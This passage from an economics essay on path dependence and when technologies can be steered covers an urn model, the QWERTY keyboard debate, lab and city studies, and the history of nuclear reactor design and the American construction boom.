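S = 1/(2(N + 1)) × N/(N + K) = 1 / (2(N + K/N + K + 1))

Only N + K/N changes as the technology spreads. Its derivative, 1 − K/N², is zero at N = √K, where the sum is smallest and steerability is greatest. If K is 100, the peak comes at ten adopters:

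| Adopters (N) | Malleability | Foresight | Steerability | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.020 | 0.0033 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.0041 | 100% |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.333 | 0.0033 | 79% |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.667 | 0.0017 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.909 | 0.0005 | 11% |

Steerability does peak, but the peak is very flat. Acting at any point from the second adopter to the fiftieth gives at least 79% of the maximum steerability. Over much of that range, doubling the number of adopters roughly halves malleability and nearly doubles foresight, so the two changes almost cancel. The flat range is wider when K is larger. If K is 10,000, steerability peaks at N = 100, but every N from 4 to 2,500 gives at least 81% of the maximum.

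In such a case, dating the peak isn't worth much effort. With K at 100, steerability is only 16% lower at N = 40 than at N = 10. Learning twice as fast, which lowers K to 50, would raise steerability at N = 10 by 83%. Steerability is already at 79% of its maximum when the urn holds only two balls, so there is no distinct window around the peak. The model supports little advice on timing beyond avoiding the late period.

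The length of the plateau in years depends on how fast the technology spreads. Going from 2 to 50 adopters takes less than five years if the number doubles every year, but 48 years if one person adopts each year.

The urn model is an illustration. Nobody has measured K for a real technology, and the model's main attraction is that its algebra is easy. It does show that a best moment can exist without mattering much, and it helps identify what would make that moment matter more.

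### What would sharpen the peak

Thresholds would make the moment of greatest steerability easier to identify. An example is the invented market from Arthur's model, in which a lead of ten decides the outcome, with foresight growing as in the urn (K = 100). The table shows steerability as a share of its peak in each case. The middle column averages over all the ways the market might develop, and the last column follows a market that happens to lock in with its hundredth adopter.

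| Adopters so far | Urn | Threshold market, average | Threshold market that locks in at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | 79% | 100% | 67% |
| 100 | 60% | 81% | 0% |
| 200 | 40% | 31% | 0% |

Acting very early does little good in this case, because malleability is no higher at the start than later and foresight is close to zero. Someone planning in advance, who knows only the averages, should aim to act between the 26th and 100th adopters, when steerability is at least 80% of its peak. Someone in the market that locks in at the 100th adopter would see steerability climb until the 99th and then drop to zero. They would get some warning if they could count adopters and knew the threshold. But when a technology is nine adopters ahead, there is an even chance that the next one will lock in the market.

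Urn models can also have thresholds. Suppose each newcomer asks three earlier adopters, chosen at random, and follows the majority. If 60% of adopters have red, the newcomer will choose red with a probability of about 65%, so red's share tends to rise. If 40% have red, the probability is about 35%, so red's share tends to fall. *Universal function of the non-equilibrium phase transition of nonlinear Pólya urn* (2020) discusses feedback with this kind of S-shaped curve, in which early chance decides which of two stable outcomes the market reaches. An extra adopter can still matter late if the two technologies have nearly equal shares, but matters little once one is well ahead. The best time to act therefore depends on how close the shares are as well as on the technology's age.

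A single decision-maker who makes a sudden, large commitment would sharpen the peak further. Suppose an ordinary Pólya urn holds ten balls of each colour when a government orders 180 of one colour. If it orders red, the expected final share of red is 95%, and if it orders blue, 5%. Persuading the government to switch colours therefore changes the expected share by 90 percentage points. An ordinary adopter changes it by 2.4 points just before the order, and by less than half a point just after it if they choose the colour the government didn't order.

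The urn's plateau was flat because thousands of people each made a small commitment. When a few large buyers or a legislature make most of the commitment at once, the case for a decisive moment is much stronger. That moment may also be easier to predict, since a tender has a closing date and a bill has a scheduled vote.

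## How good is the evidence that technologies get locked in?

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Economists have argued about it since *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) described how it came to dominate.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error until the bars clashed less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished what became the QWERTY layout. Few people bought the machine, and the United States had little more than 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were then bringing out designs that did not need QWERTY because they had no bars to jam. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of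 English words. The industry was still converging on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. Employers then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and typists had a reason to learn the layout that most employers owned. Changing a machine's layout was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise too early on "the wrong system". His evidence was a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists supposedly became so much faster on it that retraining them paid for itself within ten days.

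On this account, the keyboard layout could still be changed for about fifteen years, and someone who bought a few thousand machines might have changed the outcome. But nobody at the time could have chosen Dvorak's layout, which came forty years later. The real alternative was the Ideal keyboard, and David cites no typing tests of it.

### Was it the wrong keyboard?

*The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular version of the argument in *Reason*, describes their search for the Navy's report, which several academics had cited. Neither the Navy Library nor the Library of Congress could produce a copy, but one eventually turned up at Dvorak International.

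In the Navy's experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak for 83 hours and sped up by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and sped up by 28%. The Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Dvorak group would still be ahead after correcting for that. But the Navy did not explain in the report how it chose either group, and the Dvorak typists had above-average dexterity and oddly low starting speeds, so they had room to improve on any keyboard. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and apparently ran the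 experiment himself.

Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, ran a more careful test for the federal government in the 1950s. Ten typists trained for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, but improved more slowly than the QWERTY group. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced typists on common pairs of letters and estimated Dvorak's speed advantage at 4.0%.

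These samples are tiny. Everyone in them already knew QWERTY, so they are a poor guide to which layout a beginner should learn. Suppose that Dvorak is 4% faster, and that an experienced typist needs 100 hours of paid training to regain their old speed. The employer recovers those hours only after 2,500 hours of typing (100 ÷ 0.04), which is more than a year of full-time work, and loses money if the typist leaves sooner. A beginner doesn't need this retraining. It might therefore not be worth retraining anyone who already knows QWERTY, even if the layout is slightly worse for everyone who learns it.

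Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that QWERTY owed its lead to luck. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and typists on other layouts did well in them. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a rival keyboard. Manufacturers could still have promoted a better layout later, since they ran placement services for typists as late as 1923.

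### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists make strong claims about path dependence with evidence that supports only weak ones, so in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* they divide it into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when somebody happens to part their hair on the left and does so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that it would. In the third degree, which is the only one they count as a remediable error, people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome but failed to take it.

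When people make a second-degree mistake, the technology may still be malleable, but they can't foresee which option will turn out better, so they can't steer toward it. A missed window would have to be a third-degree mistake, in which people could have known at the time that another option was better.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree cases to be rare because somebody could usually profit from preventing them. In a version of Arthur's example where technology A is better at first and B is better later, an owner of A who expected 100 adopters could afford to spend at most 1,450 to attract the first ones, while an owner of B could afford 2,090. B's owner could outbid A's because B creates more value in the end.

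Sony's Betamax had the American home video market almost to itself for nearly two years, but this head start did not lock in the market. Betamax cassettes were smaller than those of its rival, VHS, and held less tape. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Betamax could, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

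The argument holds only if the technology has an owner who can foresee the later benefits and collect a share of them. Video formats had such owners, but touch typing did not, because an employer who paid to retrain typists risked losing them to another firm. David suggests this may be why the Navy, rather than a business, ran the retraining experiment.

### The replies from David's side

David answered that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined serious lock-in so narrowly that it could almost never occur. If everyone would gain from switching, even after paying all the costs of organising the switch, sensible people would already have switched. He also pointed out that governments can sometimes fix problems that private bargaining cannot.

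His more interesting objection is that the damage from a bad choice may be spread over decades of coping with it. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, gives the example of the millennium bug, which arose because old software stored years as two digits and which he expected to cost about $300 billion to repair. At each point, patching the software was cheaper for a firm than starting again, so an economist who looked only at the latest decision would see nothing inefficient, even though a different decision earlier might have avoided much of the bill. For the same reason, he thought a fair assessment of QWERTY would have to compare layouts on several generations of manual typewriters, not just on a modern keyboard.

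David also argued that his critics should have to show that the market chose the best option, because economic theory gives no reason to expect this when a technology has strong network effects. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how good QWERTY is, and David did not try to defend the Navy's figures. By 1999 he thought it "just plain silly" to treat QWERTY's efficiency as crucial to the wider debate, and he wanted economists to look at other cases, such as the nuclear reactors Cowan had studied.

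When Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl defended David, Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, objected that they had misunderstood the challenge, which was to show that somebody could have remedied the outcome beforehand. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, have argued that QWERTY came from deliberate design and patent strategy, not from an accident. This is less damaging to David than it sounds, because by an accident he meant that the people who made the choice were thinking about things other than its long-run effects. Remington's engineers could have designed the keyboard carefully without considering touch typists.

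The QWERTY keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlive the reason for adopting it. But the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout is disputed and probably a few per cent at most, so the case does little to show that markets settle on bad technologies.

### Laboratory markets

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can decide in advance which option is better. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this in *The Quest for QWERTY*, using markets with two people of one type and two of another, who can be thought of as buyers and sellers. In each round, everyone chose between two platforms. People earned more when the other type chose the same platform and less when their own type did.

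Hossain and Morgan ran sixty contests between a better and a worse platform, some of which gave the worse one a head start, and people never got stuck on the worse platform, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). In one version, only the worse platform was open for the first five rounds, and then people could choose freely for ten. Everybody earned 9 points a round if all four people chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one, but anyone who switched to the better platform alone earned only 1.

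Bozzo (2009) objected that the game did not have increasing returns in David's sense, so nobody should have expected lock-in. The game did leave out much of what made typewriters hard to change, since players had no skills to relearn and no equipment to replace. A player who switched first gave up 6 points for one round and could switch back in the next, whereas a typist who tried Dvorak had to spend weeks retraining.

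Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students and found that the result was fragile. With the original payoffs, people again moved to the better platform. They then raised one payoff, the reward for being the only seller facing both buyers (or the only buyer facing both sellers) on the worse platform. In one version it rose from 13 points to 24, before an access fee. The change did not affect which outcomes were stable, so a perfectly rational group should have ignored it. But the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten rounds.

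The students had not locked in to the worse platform either. In the final contests, 27% of them changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Temptation had kept them from agreeing on a platform, which is different from what David described. But the head start, which took up a third of the contest, did have a modest effect on the rest of it. When the worse platform had opened first, students were 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the new payoffs and 9 points less likely under the original ones, though the second estimate is less certain.

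Culture may be easier to steer. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some people chose without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the differences in the songs' popularity between worlds had to come from chance and imitation.

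The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, came first in one world and fortieth in another. This is the clearest demonstration of path dependence in the literature, because the researchers effectively ran the same process eight times. It shows that small early events can matter a great deal when the options are of similar quality, though it also matters less then which option wins.

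In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested a deliberate push by inverting the popularity ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most successful, and then letting new visitors download songs. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Inverting the ranking was the largest possible change to it, and the effect lasted longest where song quality gave people the least reason to undo it.

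### Cities that recovered and cities that stayed

Cities have increasing returns because firms and workers gain from being near one another, and wars and geography have subjected cities to shocks that researchers could not impose. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) studied the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities. Some cities lost half their population as people died or fled. If city size were an accident of history, such a shock should have moved some cities permanently up or down the ranking, but most returned to their old rank within about fifteen years. Even Hiroshima had returned to its pre-war growth trend by about 1975.

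*Portage and Path Dependence* (Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin, 2012) found that the locations of towns appear to get locked in. Boats travelling up many rivers in the eastern United States had to stop at rapids, where people carried the cargo overland. Towns grew up at these portage sites, including Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia. Canals and railways later made the carrying unnecessary, but the sites are still more densely populated than comparable places nearby, well over a century after they lost their original advantage.

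The Japanese and American studies are compatible, although economists often cite the first against path dependence and the second for it. In both, an established city survived an event that might have ended it. Bombing destroyed Hiroshima's buildings but did not change its harbour, its land titles or people's expectation that there would be a city there. Portage drew people to sites when there were few rival towns. A modest advantage may therefore determine where a city grows, even if enormous destruction does not move it once it exists.

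This fits the idea that change gets harder with age, but the early push was substantial, since portage gave its towns a daily commercial advantage for generations. The two studies also differ in country, century and type of shock, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of timing.

A third case shows how hard it can be to move something established. Before the Second World War, Germany's main air hub was in Berlin. In *History and Industry Location*, Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf (2011) showed that the division of the country moved the hub to Frankfurt, and found no sign that it returned after reunification in 1990. Neither geography nor Berlin's long early lead had fixed the hub's location, but it took a partition that lasted four decades to change it.

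### Car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues measured path dependence directly by following the patents of firms in the car industry over several decades. They classed the patents as clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) or dirty (internal combustion engines). Firms that had filed more clean patents in the past went on to file more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. Firms whose researchers worked in countries where other inventors filed many clean patents also tended to file more of them.

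Fuel prices could still change the direction of innovation. A 10% rise in fuel prices, including tax, was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. In the researchers' simulations, fuel prices had to be about 40% higher for the stock of clean knowledge to overtake the dirty stock within fifteen years. Path dependence makes the initial change of direction harder, because the dirty technology starts with far more accumulated knowledge, but it later helps to keep the industry on its new course. A large tax that lasts for years is hard to describe as an intervention made at the right moment.

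A firm's past patents could also predict its later ones without having caused them. Suppose a company files ten battery patents every decade because its founder loves batteries. Its patents in one decade would perfectly predict those in the next, but a subsidy that paid for five extra patents now would not lead to any extra patents later. Aghion and colleagues tried to correct for lasting differences between firms, as any study of path dependence must, but such corrections are never complete.

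### Spurious persistence

A similar problem affects the large literature that traces modern differences between places to events centuries ago. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many of its results may be statistical artefacts. Neighbouring places resemble one another in income, climate, religion and almost everything else, so a study of 200 districts may contain only as much information as a study of 20 unrelated ones. Ordinary significance tests will then greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

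Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals that link a historical variable, such as exposure to some old institution, to a modern outcome. He replaced the historical variable with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In many of the studies, this noise predicted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. When he instead replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often "explained" that noise too.

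One answer is that the criticism applies to particular studies, not to the whole approach. Researchers can, for example, compare close neighbours on either side of an old border instead of distant regions that differ in many ways. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson's *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference* (2022) offers another answer, a method for calculating margins of error that remain valid when nearby places are very similar. The criticism still holds for any study whose result disappears under the stricter test.

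The portage study is less vulnerable to Kelly's criticism than most, because Bleakley and Lin could compare each site with other points along the same river and the same line of rapids. The Japanese study measured recovery from a shock with a known date, so it does not depend on a resemblance between patterns centuries apart. The criticism gives the most reason to doubt broad claims that an ancient event still shapes whole regions, which are also the claims that make history look easiest to influence with a small early push.

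### Persistence, inefficiency and a short period of influence

It is well established that technologies and cities persist after their original advantages have gone. It is much harder to show that they persist in an *inefficient* form, because people learn so little about an alternative after abandoning it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the payoffs themselves. When they did, participants mostly either settled on the better option or failed to settle on any.

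Neither finding would show that there was a short period when a small push would have changed the result. To show that, researchers would have to apply the same push at different dates and compare the effects, which none of the studies above did. Hossain and Morgan always gave the head start in the first five rounds, and Salganik and Watts did not test inverting the ranking at a series of stages. Either experiment could easily be adapted, for example by giving one platform its five-round monopoly in the middle of the contest. Historians have fewer chances to make this comparison, because no two towns receive the same push a century apart.

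Even David did not think that a technology typically has only one such period. He wrote in 1999 that real histories pass through a succession of critical junctures, and that the story of a system becoming locked in after just one is an idealisation. He considered keyboards and railway gauges useful for teaching because they settled into a standard long ago and then kept it. He thought most technologies are disrupted more often.

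## When could nuclear power have been steered?

Someone who wanted to steer nuclear power could have tried to change which reactors people built or how many. The two became hard to change at different times.

A reactor splits atoms of uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine. Every power reactor needs a coolant to carry the heat away. Most also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, can do both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs fewer and works with natural uranium. Graphite with a gas coolant also works with natural uranium. Fast reactors have no moderator, and many use liquid sodium as coolant.

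### From a hundred designs to two

In 1955, experts could list about 100 types of reactor that were not obviously impractical. By 1958 they were seriously considering about 12, and by 1975 only two distinct types were on the market. Robin Cowan tells this history in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) and argues that light-water reactors won mainly because the US Navy adopted them early.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (Di Nucci, 2019) describes the two designs that the Navy put to sea. Westinghouse built a light-water reactor for the *Nautilus*, and General Electric built a sodium-cooled one for the *Seawolf*. The *Seawolf* had persistent trouble with its superheaters, and the Navy made light water its standard. By 1962, the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines in service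 and 30 under construction.

Rickover's choice of pressurised light water reactors was probably a good one for submarines. The Soviet Union developed its submarine reactors independently and also concentrated on that design. By historical accident, a good submarine engine became the starting point for power stations, which have different needs. A power station doesn't have to fit inside a hull, and its owners care more than a navy does about fuel costs and waste.

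The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in 1949, helped lead the United States to adapt submarine reactor technology for a power station. According to Cowan, the American government wanted a working civilian reactor quickly because it had lost its nuclear monopoly, and partly because it feared that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union. Rickover had been developing a larger light-water reactor for an aircraft carrier, and when that project was in danger, he offered to adapt the reactor for civilian use. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The resulting plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

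Europe might still have chosen gas-cooled graphite reactors, which Britain and France were already building. The French hoped that Euratom, the new European atomic energy community, would spread theirs across the continent. But in 1958 Euratom signed an agreement with the United States, which offered cheap loans, deferred payment for fuel and guarantees of the fuel's performance. To qualify, a project had to use a type of reactor already at an advanced stage of development in the United States. According to Di Nucci, the programme sold only three plants but did a great deal to bring light-water technology to Europe.

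Cowan thinks the agreement also influenced American buyers. American utilities became more confident in light-water reactors because Europeans were willing to pass over gas-graphite ones, and the utilities' orders then reassured the Europeans. Each side treated the other's choice as evidence for light water, though neither had much experience of running large reactors.

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 of these fixed-price plants and finds that both companies lost a lot of money on them. The companies stopped making such offers in mid-1966.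 But in the next year and a half utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price, apparently because they had taken the promotional prices as evidence of what plants cost.

A decisive moment is most plausible when a few people make very large commitments, as they did with nuclear power. But nuclear power had several such moments, and different people could act at each. An admiral had the most influence around 1950, diplomats in 1958, and two manufacturers in 1963. A citizen who wanted a better power station would have had little say in any of these decisions, and in 1950 would have had to guess that a submarine engine would matter to power stations.

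### Was there a better reactor to choose?

Cowan argues that light-water reactors were probably inferior to at least one rival design. By the late 1980s, heavy-water reactors had produced a larger share of their potential output than light-water reactors had, perhaps partly because they can refuel without shutting down. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors performed very badly at first, but they too had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

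Gillespie and colleagues reach a less flattering conclusion about the rivals. They find that light water was the most economical and reliable technology in the American government's experiments and demonstration plants. The alternatives did badly:

| Plant | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | Equipment failures; the government abandoned the concept in 1964 |
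| Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium-cooled fast reactor | Started in 1963; part of the core melted in 1966 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Cooled and moderated by an organic liquid | Started two years after completion; government support for the concept ended in the same year |
| Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor | Heavy water | Delays and operating problems |

These trials are good evidence of how ready each design was in 1963, but not of how good it could have become. Dozens of naval reactors had already used light water, whereas most rival designs had been tried in only one or two small experiments. Hallam was also very different from the successful experiment it was meant to scale up. The government signed a contract for Fermi even though its safety advisers wanted more research and a smaller fast reactor had melted down in 1955. Some light-water plants failed too. Pathfinder, a boiling-water reactor in South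 Dakota with an unusual system for superheating its steam, never entered commercial operation.

The two accounts are compatible. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived. Nobody could have observed that benefit for any design in 1955, or for an abandoned design since. Gillespie and colleagues describe the evidence buyers had at the time, which favoured light water.

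For somebody trying to steer reactor design in the 1950s, foresight was the problem. A 1954 comparison that Cowan cites estimated the cost of electricity from several types:

| Reactor type | Estimated cost (cents per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|
| Boiling light water | 0.64 |
| Fast breeder | 0.65 |
| Pressurised light water | 0.68 |
| Sodium-graphite | 1.03 |

Its author, Theodore Stern, warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of uncertainty. In 1957 the trade journal *Nucleonics* held a debate on whether natural or enriched uranium was the better fuel. An executive of Canada's nuclear company, which was developing heavy-water reactors, argued for natural uranium, and one from Westinghouse argued for enriched. An outsider probably could not have chosen much better than by chance.

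Reactor design was therefore highly malleable in the early 1950s but not very steerable, at least for anyone who wanted to pick the best type. If light water was a mistake, it looks like a second-degree one in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, because nobody could have foreseen it. The strongest case for a missed opportunity is that the government could have kept paying for several designs until each had a fair trial, without anyone needing to know which was best. But this would have been expensive, and even Cowan's perfect planner sometimes gives up on the better technology after a run of bad luck.

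Britain and France backed a different design, but their experience doesn't settle the question. They chose gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors largely because they wanted plutonium for bombs and because the United States had a near monopoly on enriching uranium. Britain announced a programme of 12 plants in 1955 and tripled the planned capacity after the Suez crisis. Five industrial groups then built five plants, so different from one another that Di Nucci says each could count as a prototype. The advanced gas-cooled reactors that followed were a commercial disaster, and Britain exported only two plants of the earlier type. France switched to light-water reactors after Charles de Gaulle left office in 1969.

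A better-managed programme of gas-cooled reactors might have succeeded. Britain ordered a series of large plants before learning much from the early ones, and American utilities were about to make much the same mistake with light-water reactors. This is a reason to think that the pace of building did more damage than the choice of coolant.

### Orders without experience

Between 1963 and 1975, utilities bought all of the American commercial plants that Gillespie and colleagues cover. The first full-scale plants started up in 1968 and 1969. By then utilities had already ordered 70 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, nearly a third of the 222 GW they would order during the whole boom. About 45 utilities had ordered or built a nuclear plant before Oyster Creek produced any commercial electricity.

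The feedback lag, or the time between committing to a plant and learning how it turned out, was about six years. How much this matters depends on how fast orders grow. If the total amount ordered doubles every T years and the lag is L years, the share of it that is old enough to have taught anybody anything is

2^(−L/T)

American nuclear capacity doubled about every two years between 1962 and 1976. If orders grew at the same rate, only an eighth of the capacity ordered by any given date would have been ordered at least six years earlier. If orders had doubled every six years, the share would have been half. Buyers can therefore make better-informed decisions by shortening the lag or ordering more slowly. The formula overstates how much experience buyers in the 1960s could draw on, because for most of that decade no full-scale plant had run.

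The little experience that existed came from much smaller reactors. Cowan points out that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the reactors ordered that year averaged 926 megawatts. Manufacturers said that bigger plants would be cheaper per unit of output, and utilities took their word for it.

Government statisticians later tested the claim on completed plants, and Gillespie and colleagues reproduce their estimates. If construction time stayed the same, doubling a reactor's size cut its cost per kilowatt by about a third. But doubling the size also lengthened construction by about two thirds, and delay was expensive. Combining the estimates gives

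2^(−0.569 + 1.210 × 0.732) ≈ 1.25

so a reactor twice as large cost about 25% *more* per kilowatt. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect may have been close to zero, but utilities had expected a large saving. Large units and long lead times were among Collingridge's warning signs, and here the first caused the second.

Costs rose throughout the boom. The average real cost of building a unit of capacity more than quadrupled between the plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. Stricter safety rules caused some of the increase, but utilities also added to it. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that builders started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

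Demand then grew more slowly than planners had assumed. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock, and by about 3% a year from the late 1970s. A utility that planned ten years ahead for 7% growth and got 3% would have 46% more capacity than it needed (1.07¹⁰ ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.46). Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 American utilities had 35% more. Collingridge's hedging circle had broken down because plentiful power no longer created the demand that planners forecast.

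Unlike steering reactor design, steering the scale of construction in 1966 did not require knowing which technology was best. It was public knowledge that no full-scale plant had run and that the first results were two or three years away. A rule limiting new orders until then would have been simple to write, and the Atomic Energy Commission had the licensing power to impose something like it. But the agency's job included promoting nuclear power. Utilities had little reason to restrain themselves either, since their customers bore much of the risk of cost overruns.

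Whether a pause would have been better depends on the goal. It would probably have saved electricity customers a lot of money. But if utilities had waited for results from 1969 and then ordered cautiously, the slump in demand after 1973 might have stopped the expansion before they had built many plants. The United States would then have burned more coal, causing more deaths from air pollution and higher carbon emissions. Someone who cares most about the climate could therefore reasonably prefer the utilities' reckless ordering to a pause.

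### Did the scale of building become fixed?

Utilities could still cancel reactors after ordering them, and according to Koomey and Hultman, they eventually cancelled more than half, including every one ordered after 1973. Feedback did reach them, but too late to affect most of the plants that now exist.

The boom was already slowing when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the event many people say ended it. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Few new reactors were being ordered by then, and interest rates were heading for about 20%, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to earn anything. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had a comparable accident.

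Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet, and that nuclear power could otherwise have displaced enough fossil fuel to prevent 2.3 million premature deaths. The fact that 40% of cancellations came before the accident doesn't refute this by itself, because the other 60% came later and the industry might have recovered without it. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules delayed plants under construction and made them more expensive. But the industry already had falling orders, surplus capacity and rising costs, so it was not on course for the rapid growth that Poberejsky and Gex's estimate requires. The accident probably made a recovery less likely, but the boom had ended several years earlier.

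The cancellations are evidence that the scale of nuclear power could still change in the 1970s. They are weaker evidence that people could steer it, because oil prices and interest rates, which campaigners did not control, were major causes. France and Germany are better tests of steering because their governments changed course deliberately.

In March 1974, a few months after the oil shock, the French prime minister Pierre Messmer announced a large programme of nuclear construction. France had little oil, coal or gas. It went on to build more than fifty light-water reactors, and by 1990 they supplied about three quarters of its electricity. The state owned the electricity company, so a small group of officials could make a decision that in the United States was spread over dozens of utilities. They could also learn from some American experience. France had already settled on light-water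 reactors, mostly under American licences, so in 1974 the officials had little choice of design but could still decide how many reactors to build.

Germany decided more than once to reduce its nuclear power. Its government agreed with the utilities in 2000 to phase it out, but a later government extended the lives of the plants in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, that same government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. The state agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, a large sum but one that an economy of Germany's size could afford.

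Germany's exit from nuclear power came half a century after its first nuclear plant, so the technology was still under political control at that age. The exit removed the risk of a serious accident and stopped adding to the stock of nuclear waste, but it also took away low-carbon electricity while the country was still burning coal. People who weigh these effects differently will disagree about whether the exit was an improvement.

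A nuclear fleet is easier to shrink than to expand. A government can close a plant in a day, but building a replacement takes many years. Since the boom, the United States has built two new reactors from scratch, both at Vogtle in Georgia, and they were years late and far over budget. How easily a technology can be steered late in its life may therefore depend a great deal on whether the aim is to expand it or shrink it.

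### Reactors that use something other than ordinary water

Light-water reactors make up more than four fifths of the world's power reactors, but other designs never disappeared. Canada and India run heavy-water reactors, Russia has sodium-cooled fast reactors, and China has a gas-cooled plant that began commercial operation in 2023. In the United States, developers have returned to several ideas that the government tried in the 1950s and 1960s.

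The most advanced of these projects is Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactor that TerraPower is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The reactor entered Britain's design assessment process in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*, 2026). In September, the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the Kemmerer project. TerraPower said that construction would continue and that the plant would still enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026).

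Molten-salt reactors are further behind. Oak Ridge National Laboratory started one in 1965. World Nuclear News' *US DOE funding to accelerate molten salt reactor development* (2026) describes a new experiment, with government funding, that should achieve its first sustained chain reaction in 2027. The next step after more than sixty years is another experiment, which gives some idea of how far abandonment can set a technology back.

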